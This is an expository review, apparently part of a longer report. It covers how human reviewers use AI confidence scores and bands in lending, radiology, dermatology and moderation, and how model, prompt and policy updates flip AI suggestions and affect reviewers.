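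The certainty percentage influenced participants more, although it could not help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones, because the researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was equally common on both. Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty.

Despite this, all three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. The documents are the most plausible reason. People said they had relied on the documents in 68% of decisions and on the certainty percentage in 31%, and nearly two-thirds of people opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside pages, 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. But the experiment had no group without documents, so it can't measure how much the documents improved decisions. Choosing more research also had no downside for participants, whereas a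 moderator who asks for more research on every third case will fall behind.

Explanations partly replaced reading. Of the participants who saw no explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw them, yet all three groups judged the verdicts about equally well. Explanations may save reviewers some time if they summarise the evidence fairly. In a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The participants could check the explanations against the documents, and some reported finding errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations.

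## Experiments with working professionals

Unlike the online participants in most experiments so far, loan officers, radiologists and other professionals have long experience of similar decisions and habits formed by their training, and at work they often have information about a case that the AI lacks. Any of these differences could change how they use a score. An experiment with loan specialists is the most direct test of whether reviewers decide better with a band than with the score it is based on.

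### How a band can help a biased reviewer

By Blackwell's theorem, showing a band instead of the exact estimate cannot help a perfectly rational reviewer. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) models a reviewer who weighs the evidence badly. A loan officer reads an application and estimates the chance that the applicant will repay. The AI makes its own estimate, and the lender decides in advance whether to show the officer that number or only which side of a cut-off it falls on. The lender and the officer want the same result. The officer may combine the two estimates in almost any biased way, as long as a higher AI estimate never makes them less willing to approve.

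In the following invented example, the officer has no information beyond what the AI uses, so the AI's score is the best estimate available. Both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so the officer should approve every applicant who scores above 50%, which includes all three applicants here. But the officer trusts their own estimate too much and averages it with the AI's. When told only that a score is "above 50%", the officer treats it as 80%, the average for scores in that range.

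| Officer's own estimate | AI score | Officer sees the score | Officer sees "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 60% | 47.5%, deny | 57.5%, approve |
| 35% | 95% | 65%, approve | 57.5%, approve |
| 15% | 95% | 55%, approve | 47.5%, deny |

The band helps the first applicant by grouping a lukewarm score with much stronger ones. It makes no difference to the second, and it hurts the third because the officer no longer sees how good that applicant's score is. The overall effect depends on how many applicants resemble the first and how many resemble the third, so Dreyfuss and Hoong treat it as a question for experiment.

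They do prove that if the lender knew the officer's own estimate in each case, some two-level signal would always beat the full score for a biased officer. Lenders rarely know this, so they need one cut-off for all cases. In the model, the best single cut-off is close to the point where the AI's evidence alone would justify approval. This holds under two main conditions: a small change in the cut-off must not greatly affect who follows the message, and the cases in which officers follow it must resemble the rest. Dreyfuss and Hoong think both conditions are common, because few people would react differently to cut-offs of 50% and 52%, and the officers who ignore the message are mostly those with very strong opinions in either direction.

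### The loan trial

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Hoong had 149 loan specialists in the United States judge real applications from the lender Home Credit. The specialists had an average of 12 years' experience. They saw the size of the loan, the repayments, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. An AI trained on about 300,000 applicants and their repayment records had all the same information.

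After 10 practice cases, each specialist judged 50 applications, 10 in each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every right decision. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's estimate of the probability of repayment. In the other three they saw only whether that estimate was above 30%, 50% or 70%, respectively. The researchers explained how the AI worked and how accurate it was, and the specialists could reread the explanation at any time.

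| What specialists saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| The full probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

When both kinds of right decision earned equal rewards, the model predicted that a 50% cut-off would work best. That cut-off beat the full probability by 4 percentage points and no AI by 6. Specialists also took about 3 seconds (7%) less per application than with the full probability. The gain came mainly from specialists approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have denied, especially when the specialists' own estimate was between 34% and 66%.

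The badly placed cut-offs were no better than having no AI. With the cut-off at 70%, the message for an applicant with a score of 60% is that the score is below 70%, which sounds like advice to deny even though the applicant will probably repay. Specialists partly allowed for this by approving more of the applicants below the cut-off when it was higher, but not enough to make the signal useful.

The 4-point gain has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. Adjusting for which applications appeared in each condition reduces the gain to 2.9 points. The preregistered plan for *Coarsening Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (Hoong and Dreyfuss, 2024) called for 300 participants, about twice as many as finished.

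The result is also weaker evidence about confidence bands than it first seems. When both mistakes cost the same, "above 50%" means "approve" and "below 50%" means "deny", so the winning display was equivalent to a suggestion without a confidence score. It beat a probability without a suggestion. The trial did not test a suggestion and a probability together, which is what most review screens would show. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, adding a probability to a prediction made lay participants slightly more accurate. It is quite possible that loan specialists need a clear suggestion and would also benefit from a confidence score beside it.

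### Where to put the cut-off

A lender that knows its costs can easily set the cut-off with the earlier rule for accepting a suggestion, using the loss on a bad loan and the missed profit on a good one as the two costs. If a bad loan loses four times as much as a good one earns, the cut-off should be 80%. The 70% cut-off, which did worst in the trial, would then be much closer to the right place than the 50% one. A designer should therefore calculate the cut-off from the lender's own costs rather than copy one from the trial.

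The specialists would not have chosen the best cut-off. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked them for their ideal cut-off, many put it above 50%, perhaps because their training had taught them to look for clearly good applicants. At the end, 69 chose to see the full probability, 45 chose a two-level signal and 35 chose no AI. Of those who had done best with a two-level signal, only 31% chose one, and half chose the full probability. Asking reviewers which display they prefer is therefore a poor way to find the one that helps them most.

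One cut-off may also not suit everyone. Compared with no AI, the 50% signal raised accuracy by 9.5 points for men but only 2.6 for women, although both groups did about equally well alone. Using a statistical model and each specialist's past decisions, Dreyfuss and Hoong estimated that 45% of specialists would do better with a cut-off of 30% or 70%, and that giving each person their best cut-off would add 2.5 points on average. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a two-stage trial with 200 to 300 loan staff to test this prediction.

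The cut-offs follow a different rule when reviewers can choose to check a suggestion more closely. *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* (Yang, 2025) presents a model in which they belong at the points where a costly review starts or stops being worthwhile. In the earlier example, where a careful check cost 0.3, checking was the best choice for any score between 0.3 and 0.925, so Yang's approach would put the edges of the middle band near those two points. That band would include both 0.75 and 0.85, even though a reviewer who couldn't check should reject a suggestion scored 0.75 and accept one scored 0.85. A moderation team should therefore decide whether reviewers will use the bands to choose a decision or to choose how closely to check.

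A new model version can change what a band means even if the cut-off stays the same. If a better model gives more extreme scores, those above 50% might average 90% instead of 80%, so the same message would deserve more weight. A designer can recalculate the bands when the AI changes, which Dreyfuss and Hoong see as an advantage of using bands, but someone has to do it.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't

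The loan specialists had no relevant information that the AI lacked. If they had followed the AI on every application, they would have been right 82% of the time, compared with 73.8% with the best signal. The confidence band helped by getting them to override the AI less often. An organisation in this position could do better by leaving the decision to the AI, unless the law or its own rules require a person to decide.

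Many reviewers have extra knowledge, and a band can then do harm, as in the earlier example of the moderator who read the rest of a thread. Suppose an officer learns in an interview that an applicant's employer is about to close, which divides the odds of repayment by three. The right cut-off is then 75%, and an officer who sees only "above 50%" can't tell whether the score is high enough. With equally strong good news, the right cut-off would be 25%. A single line at 50% suits neither case, and the loss grows as the reviewer's own evidence gets stronger. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information that the AI does not, such as an interview.

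Field studies suggest that such knowledge matters in lending. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI than when they accepted its recommendations automatically. This account comes from Lu's own university. The result need not contradict the loan trial, because questioning the AI helps only people who have some basis for correcting it.

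It is hard to measure how much value loan officers add. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of small business lending, notes that many lenders still rely on loan officers, particularly when informal knowledge about the borrower is important. It compares the profit from officers' decisions with the profit from following the AI. But a discussant objected in *The value of Man in AI and Man* that nobody observed what would have happened if the lender had followed the AI. The study had to estimate this, partly by assuming that a borrower's risk of default would be the same on a loan of a different size, length or interest rate.

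### Radiologists who saw the AI's probabilities

Radiologists often have information that an image-reading AI lacks, such as the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this information and the AI's probabilities each helped. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the clinical history, or with both. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used only the image.

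Medical records rarely settle which diagnosis was right, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient. The researchers counted an abnormality as present if the radiologists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with an expert panel.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments. The AI's probabilities did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its probabilities. Seeing the probabilities improved assessments when the AI was very confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved the assessments of radiologists who were unsure and worsened those of radiologists who were confident.

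Lack of preparation is an unlikely explanation. Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, studied 50 example patients with its output and had to pass a comprehension test. In a survey at the end, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people combine evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

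The radiologist's own odds are their odds, before seeing the AI's prediction, that the abnormality is present. The AI evidence is how many times more likely that prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent, given what the radiologist already knows. A perfectly rational radiologist would have b = d = 1. In the model that best fitted the data, b was smaller than d, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement.

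The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist to give an abnormality a 40% chance, and the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow. If the prediction were new evidence, it would double the odds and raise the chance to 57%. A radiologist who treats it as new evidence may order a follow-up, although the right estimate is still 40%.

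The second mistake, counting shared evidence twice, explains why the AI's probabilities could do harm, because it can leave radiologists worse off with the AI's prediction than without it. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting the AI, on its own, would still leave them better off. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general model around the same mistake, in which the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether AI advice improves or impairs decisions.

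Showing reviewers which evidence the AI used, for example that it read the image but not the history, might help them tell shared evidence from new evidence. But the radiologists knew that this AI used only the X-ray and still made the mistake, so a line on the screen may not be enough.

### One probability or seven for a skin lesion

In an experiment on skin lesions, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that the amount of detail in the display made a large difference. The experiment involved 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners, according to *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* lists the three displays as a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and a set of images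 of similar lesions.

Showing clinicians the AI's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77%. Showing them a single probability of malignancy did not improve it. The AI alone was right 80.3% of the time, so on these figures it was slightly more accurate than the clinicians who used it.

The most likely reason is that the single number didn't give clinicians enough information to choose a diagnosis. The images came from a public test set with seven diagnoses, which a later study, *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, also used. A clinician who learns that a lesion is probably malignant still has to decide between melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer. The loan specialists had only two choices, so a signal with two levels could give them all the information they needed. A moderator who has to choose between "keep", "hide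 from minors" and "remove" is closer to the clinician's position, because a single confidence band for "remove" doesn't show which of the other two is the likely alternative.

### Professionals compared with lay participants

An online experiment with lay participants led to a different conclusion about confidence bands than the loan trial did. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether factual statements were true. They had a link to a web search and, in most conditions, the probability given by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The registered plan, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), called for 2,000 people in the main test. Each participant judged eight statements under each of five arrangements.

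One arrangement, a "stoplight", reduced the AI's probability to three levels equivalent to "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true". The screen showed each level as a probability, so the experiment tested coarser numbers rather than colours or words. People were about as accurate with the stoplight as with the full probability, and less accurate without AI.

The researchers had predicted this from the first stage of the experiment, in which they measured how accurate people were at each displayed probability. A band replaces several probabilities with their average. As an invented example, suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see a probability of 0.5 and 86% of the time when they see 0.9. If they see each equally often, they are right 78% of the time overall. If they are right only 75% of the time when they see the average, 0.7, the band loses 3 percentage points of accuracy.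 The measured curve had this general shape, so the full probability was the best display in principle, although three well-chosen levels lost very little.

The two research teams disagree about why their results differ. The prediction for the fact-checkers assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on which scores the designer combined to produce it. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this assumption fails when the person and the AI have overlapping information, as in the loan trial. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky reply that their participants added information the AI lacked, whereas the loan specialists' information was a subset of the AI's. Among the fact-checkers, the correlation between people's assessments and the AI's was only 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones.

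So the overlap in information is at least as plausible an explanation as professional experience. The experiments also differed in the number of levels, the task and the feedback (the fact-checkers learned the right answer after every statement). None of these experiments gave the same cases and displays to both professionals and lay people.

These experiments show that professionals can make the same kind of mistake as lay people. The loan specialists, radiologists and fact-checkers all gave too much weight to their own judgement relative to the AI's. The causes may differ, because the fact-checkers gave about the right weight to the AI but were overconfident in their own evidence. In the loan trial, less experienced specialists were 8 points less accurate without AI than more experienced ones, and AI help closed about half the gap. Experience seems to improve unaided decisions but also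 make people less willing to take advice, which hurts when the advice is better than their own judgement.

### The case for withholding the score

If showing a score makes decisions worse in some cases, a designer could hide it in those cases. The radiology experiment supports hiding it when the AI is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most patients in that experiment should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. Among the lay fact-checkers, the best arrangement let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and left the rest to people. Showing people the AI's probability for the rest made no detectable difference.

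Fear of blame is another reason to withhold uncertain advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong describe a model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a mistake is worse for a person if they made it by going against the AI. Such a reviewer may follow even a weak suggestion to avoid blame, so withholding it can improve the decision.

Hiding scores selectively still gives reviewers a kind of confidence band. If the screen omits the score only when the AI is uncertain, reviewers will soon learn that a blank means "uncertain", even though they can't see the exact score or which way the AI leaned. A platform may also have to keep reviewers on the confident cases so that a person answers for every decision.

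The order of a list can influence experts even when the list shows no scores. When a fingerprint examiner searches a database, software returns a list of candidate prints with the most similar ones first. Dror and colleagues (2012) changed the position of the true match in lists that examiners received as part of their normal casework. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners made more false identifications near the top of the list, and they made them even when the true match was further down.

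An examiner is supposed to judge each candidate by comparing the prints, so the candidate's rank should not affect the result. Putting the candidates in random order would remove the influence of rank, but examiners would lose a useful guide to where the match probably is and would have to look carefully at the whole list. A review queue that puts the AI's most confident suggestions first creates a similar cue, even if the designer hides every score.

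## Measurements of how suggestions change with the model, the prompt and the policy

In nearly all the experiments so far, the AI stayed the same while researchers varied what people saw beside its suggestions. A version label is useful only if the suggestions change noticeably when a company changes the model, the prompt or the policy. Researchers can measure how much the suggestions change by running two configurations on the same cases, without reviewers.

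### Flip rates

A flip is a case whose suggestion changes when only the configuration changes. The flip rate is the share of cases that flip. Suppose an old and a new model each label the same 1,000 comments "remove" or "keep", and each gets 900 right.

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 840 | 60 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

With only two labels, a suggestion flips whenever exactly one of the two models is right. Here 120 comments flip, a rate of 12%, although both models are 90% accurate. At that accuracy, the flip rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the models made identical mistakes, to 20%, if they shared none.

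Half of these flips are negative flips, in which the old model was right and the new one is wrong. More accurate models produce them too. If the new model had corrected 90 of the old model's mistakes instead of 60, its accuracy would have risen to 93%, but it would still have made 60 new errors. A moderator who had learned to trust the AI on those comments would now be trusting incorrect suggestions.

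A company can count flips without knowing the right answers, but it needs those answers to tell harmful flips from useful ones. Some flips happen by chance, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Running the old configuration twice shows roughly how many chance flips to expect.

### Changes to the prompt

A seemingly trivial change to the prompt can flip a large share of the suggestions. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had language models decide whether to flag about 200 items from each of seven public test sets, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. The models had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it alone. Hu then tested two changes to the prompt, rewording the instructions and swapping the meanings of the two letters, on four open models and three of the test sets.

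The table shows results for a test set of descriptions of actions, some of them immoral. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmless items that the model flagged (false alarms), and the second is the share of harmful items that it didn't flag (misses).

| Model | Original prompt | Letters swapped | Instructions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 30% / 6% |
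| OLMo-2-7B | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 6% / 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% / 0% | 42% / 17% | 93% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% / 47% | 20% / 25% | 12% / 51% |

After the swap, Gemma went from flagging too much to missing nearly half of the harmful items. These figures imply that at least 31% of its suggestions flipped, while its accuracy fell by only about 9 percentage points. The effect was more extreme for OLMo, which mostly answered (B) regardless of what (B) meant. Nearly three-quarters of its suggestions flipped, although it was right roughly 60% of the time with either prompt.

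Rewording had less effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, the same kind of error remained the more common one. Error rates for Gemma and Qwen changed by at most 5 percentage points. But Llama's false alarm rate on another test set fell from 97% to 49%, so even a paraphrase can greatly change the error rates of some models.

These models are small and several generations old, and a prompt that asks for the word "remove" instead of a letter avoids this particular problem. The results still show why a reviewer learns little from "prompt template: version 13" alone, since the new version could flip hardly any suggestions or most of them.

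### Stability on easy posts

Models' decisions looked far more stable in a study of posts from the social network Bluesky. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts by hand and asked newer models to moderate them. They gave the models four different amounts of policy text, from about 240 words defining the labels to the full policy of about 3,000 words. Between 95% and 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same across these prompts.

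The main text doesn't break this figure down by type of post. One quarter of the posts were a random sample of Bluesky's traffic, and the researchers judged only 2.7% of them unsafe. Another quarter came from verified organisations, and none were unsafe. A model that never flagged anything would be perfectly stable on both groups and correct on 97.3% of the random posts.

Majumdar and colleagues also found that detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. Suppose a model flags 80 of 1,000 random posts when it has only the definitions, and 40 of those same 80 when it has the full policy. Its decisions stay the same for 96% of the posts, but it suggests removing half as many, which halves the queue of a moderator who sees only flagged posts. A team that wants to know how a change will affect its reviewers should therefore measure the flip rate on the cases that reach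 them.

Easy posts are probably only part of the reason these results differ from Hu's. The models were also newer, and adding detail to a policy is a more sensible change than swapping the answer letters.

### Changes to the policy

Neumann and colleagues argue that putting the policy text in the prompt is not stable enough by itself and needs thorough testing. *Policy-as-Prompt* raised a similar concern, that models are sensitive to the prompt's structure and formatting. A change in policy, unlike a change in wording, is supposed to flip some suggestions, and the difficulty is getting it to flip the right ones.

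*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same image under several policies. One privacy policy, for sharing photos on social media, allows recognisable faces and number plates, while another, for street-view maps, blocks both. A photo of a person beside a car can therefore be acceptable under the first policy and violate the second. The full test has 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and the right answer is "block" if any of them forbids the image.

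Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether a number plate was legible, and the majority answer was used for each fact. Software then determined the correct label by applying each policy to those facts as a fixed rule, so an image's label changes only when the rule changes.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure here, since a system that blocks every image gets the strict policy right each time and ignores the lenient one. Song and colleagues therefore pair cases that have the same image and type of risk but different right answers. For each image and type of risk, they calculate

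score = pairs with both decisions right / all such pairs

and then take the average, which they call the Policy Shift Score. A system that blocks everything scores zero.

| Who decided | Accuracy | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model | 52.2% | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6 |
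| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 78.1% | 72.1 |
| People | 89.0% | not reported |

Even the best general-purpose model in the table handled both sides of a policy change correctly only about half the time, so the screen can show the right policy version beside a suggestion that doesn't follow that policy. Majumdar and colleagues saw a similar failure in Llama Guard, a specialised safety model. On random posts, it did much worse than the general model it came from, and it still did worse when given Bluesky's full policy.

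Training helped most with familiar kinds of policy. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on 86% of cases when the policies resembled those in its training and on 70% when they were new. On privacy cases with new policies, it was right 15% of the time, compared with 92% for Gemini. One of these policies, for an identity-check service, reversed the usual rule by blocking everything except identity documents and bank cards.

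People also made mistakes. They were right on 88% of the cases with familiar policies and 90% of those with new ones, even though they had the full policy text and were told to read it carefully. In a separate check, annotators who saw the intended answers judged 95% of the cases sound. Song and colleagues conclude that people can easily misjudge a well-labelled case when a small clause changes the right answer.

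The test images lie close to the boundaries between policies, so a reviewer would make fewer such mistakes on an ordinary day. On the other hand, these annotators were doing an internal audit, not working through a long queue. The policies also cover different kinds of product, such as a map service and a social network, and successive editions of one platform's rules would usually differ less. The experiment gave everyone the policy text, so it can't show whether a version label would have helped.

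### Changes to the model

Researchers began to study negative flips well before the current language models. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, trace this research to work on image recognition by Yan and colleagues (2021), which Xie and colleagues extended to language models the same year. Echterhoff and colleagues later trained an extra component so that a new version would keep more of the old one's correct answers.

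Sheng and Lu measured the problem in five updates to open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as the step from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, and looked at the larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a special case. They set the models to always choose the most probable token, which removes most of the chance variation between runs. One question was about the weekly income of a teacher who teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class who each pay $15. Qwen2.5 gave the right answer, $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, apparently because it counted the classes for only one weekday.

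They define the negative flip rate as the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. In the invented example with two equally accurate models, it is 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. The rates they measured for code were often higher.

| Programming test | Problems the old model solved | Of these, the new model failed |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 43 to 125 | 10 to 17 |
| MBPP | 121 to 296 | 17 to 40 |

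The ranges across updates imply that every update broke at least 8% of the previously solved problems on the first test and about 6% on the second. A programmer who reviews AI code changes could see the assistant fail at routine tasks it used to handle. However, each model attempted each problem only once, and Cacioli (2026) argues that repeated attempts give a more reliable measure.

The new model's confidence score only partly predicts these errors. It was the strongest signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. For harder maths and code, Sheng and Lu more often improved their predictions by also measuring how much the two versions' token probabilities differed. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. Sheng and Lu suggest sending high-risk cases to a person or back to the old model. Their method requires access to the internals of both models,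 which commercial services don't provide, so the study covers only open models.

Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest compared commercial models on posts that policy experts had labelled. The table gives their results for one policy area, in percentage points above or below a single review by a trained reviewer who is not a policy expert.

| Who labelled the posts | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
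| GPT-5, baseline prompt | −8.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning setting | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.4, full policy document | +2.0 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 |

GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5 but found about the same share of violations. This comes close to measuring the effect of a commercial update, but the prompt also changed, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model. The two GPT-5.4 rows differ by 10 points in the share of violations found, which is more than many model updates achieve, even though the model's name is the same. A log that recorded only the model version would not show this difference.

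Two models can also interpret the same rules differently. Majumdar and colleagues asked the models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. In disputes over whether a post was rude or acceptable, Gemma 4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen3.5 cited the exceptions. If a platform replaced one with the other, its reviewers would in effect get suggestions based on a different reading of the same policy.

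### When "high" no longer means the same thing

An update can also change how much reviewers can rely on a confidence band. For example, the replacement for the earlier AI that made 1,000 suggestions in two bands might put more of them in the high band.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| High band | 700 suggestions, 95% right | 800 suggestions, 88% right |
| Low band | 300 suggestions, 60% right | 200 suggestions, 73% right |
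| Right suggestions overall | 845 | 850 |
| Wrong suggestions marked "high" | 35 | 96 |

The new model is slightly more accurate overall, so a company that looks only at total accuracy would approve it. But a reviewer who accepts every "high" suggestion would accept nearly three times as many wrong suggestions as before. If this reviewer decides the low-band cases on their own and gets 70% of them right, the total falls from 875 right decisions to 844, fewer than the AI would get right without a reviewer.

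The new band may also call for a different decision. If accepting a wrong suggestion is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, the reviewer should accept only suggestions with more than a 90% chance of being right. Suggestions labelled "high" meet that standard before the update but not afterwards, even though the label on the screen is the same.

Real models differ by more than this in what their scores mean. Hu corrected each model's scores with temperature scaling, which uses a single number T for each model:

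log(q / (1 − q)) = (1 / T) × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the model's original score and q is the corrected one. A T above 1 means the model is overconfident. The best T was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama, so an original score of 99% becomes about 85% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. A platform that labelled every original score above 95% "high" would give both suggestions the same label.

This correction cut the expected calibration error to between about a third and a sixth of its original value without changing any suggestions. A team has to refit T for each new model or prompt template, using cases with known answers.

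Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order by confidence, so it can't improve discrimination. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, yet it was wrong on 24.7% of the half of cases where it was most confident, compared with 8.4% for Gemma.

### Testing a configuration before it ships

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest tests new prompts on a "Golden Set" of expert-labelled posts to catch "silent quality regressions". Every label is tied to a fixed version of the policy. Engineers edit a prompt, run it on the set and compare the results with a target. For example, a team might require a score 5% better than a non-expert reviewer's, where the score is the share of violations found minus the share of harmless posts flagged.

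After launch, Dobi and colleagues continue testing by sending a random sample of each day's posts to people and periodically running the system on refreshed expert labels. Because suppliers update their models, they also fix the exact model version when the supplier allows it. They consider a test at every model update essential because they found double-digit differences between models in the share of violations found.

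A team that shows confidence bands to reviewers would also need to test each band separately, which takes a fair number of cases. If the high band's true accuracy is 88%, the accuracy measured on 100 expert-labelled cases could easily fall anywhere from 82% to 94%, so 100 cases are barely enough to distinguish 88% from 95%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. Tian and colleagues deliberately include many rare and difficult posts, and their adult content set has similar numbers of violating and harmless posts. Suppose an AI finds 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts. On a balanced set, about 95% of its "remove" suggestions are right. On random posts of which 2.7% are violations, as on Bluesky, only a third are right. A review queue usually falls between the two, so a team can't show reviewers the accuracy that a confidence band had on the expert set. It needs to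 measure accuracy on a random sample from its own queue, like the daily one at Pinterest.

When the policy changes, experts have to check their own labels too. Otherwise the test would count a suggestion that follows the new rules as an error.

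## Studies of whether reviewers notice that the AI has changed

A company that tests a new configuration before launch can see which suggestions have flipped, but its reviewers usually can't. They have learned where the old AI was reliable, and they will keep using that knowledge with the new one until they notice it is out of date.

### A better AI can make the pair worse

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a diagnosis model on her older patients. An update raises the model's accuracy from 95% to 98% overall but adds new mistakes on older patients. The doctor doesn't know about the new mistakes, so she may follow some of the wrong suggestions and make worse decisions than she did before the update.

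Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, the research behind this example, study how well an update fits what users have already learned. They measure this with a compatibility score:

compatibility score = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and the new one is right on 90, including 74 of the 80 the old one got right. The score is 74/80, or 0.925. The new model makes half as many mistakes, but six of its ten mistakes are negative flips, on cases where reviewers had learned to trust the AI.

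A new error does no harm if it falls on a kind of case the reviewer always checked anyway. Bansal and colleagues therefore call an update "locally compatible" with a particular user if it adds no errors on the cases where that user trusts the AI. A company with hundreds of reviewers can't easily find out when each of them trusts the AI, so the score counts every new error.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the paper, describes the game the researchers used to test the idea. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also work out the answer themselves, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so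 accepting every recommendation earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, it kept making mistakes on the same kind of object. For a second, the update was compatible, so Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For a third, Marvin began to fail on some objects it used to get right. Compatible updates improved results, but workers in the third group did worse than they would have done with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to relearn where it failed.

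With the same payments, a reviewer in the example of 100 cases who knows exactly where the old model fails accepts the 80 right suggestions and earns $3.20. If the reviewer keeps accepting suggestions in those 80 cases after the update, 74 are right and six are wrong, and the earnings fall by $1.20 to $2.00. A reviewer who knew exactly where the new model fails would earn $3.60, which is 40 cents more than was possible before the update.

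Workers in the game could judge a recommendation only by what they had learned about Marvin, because the researchers assigned the right answers at random. An experienced moderator can sometimes tell from the comment itself that a recommendation is implausible. But the workers saw the result of every decision, and their performance settled again after the disruption. A moderator who seldom learns the right answer might keep the old habits for much longer.

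Developers can train a model to be more compatible. Bansal and colleagues add a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old model got right

A larger λ makes training penalise new errors more heavily. In tests with data on reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, ordinary retraining on 5,000 examples instead of 200 gave compatibility scores of only 0.40 to 0.76. With the penalty, simple models at first became noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy much more. These were small classifiers and large jumps in training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how compatible an updated language model would be. A platform that rents its model from a supplier can't change how the supplier trains it, but it can calculate the score for each candidate model before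 choosing one.

### Whether people notice a change by themselves

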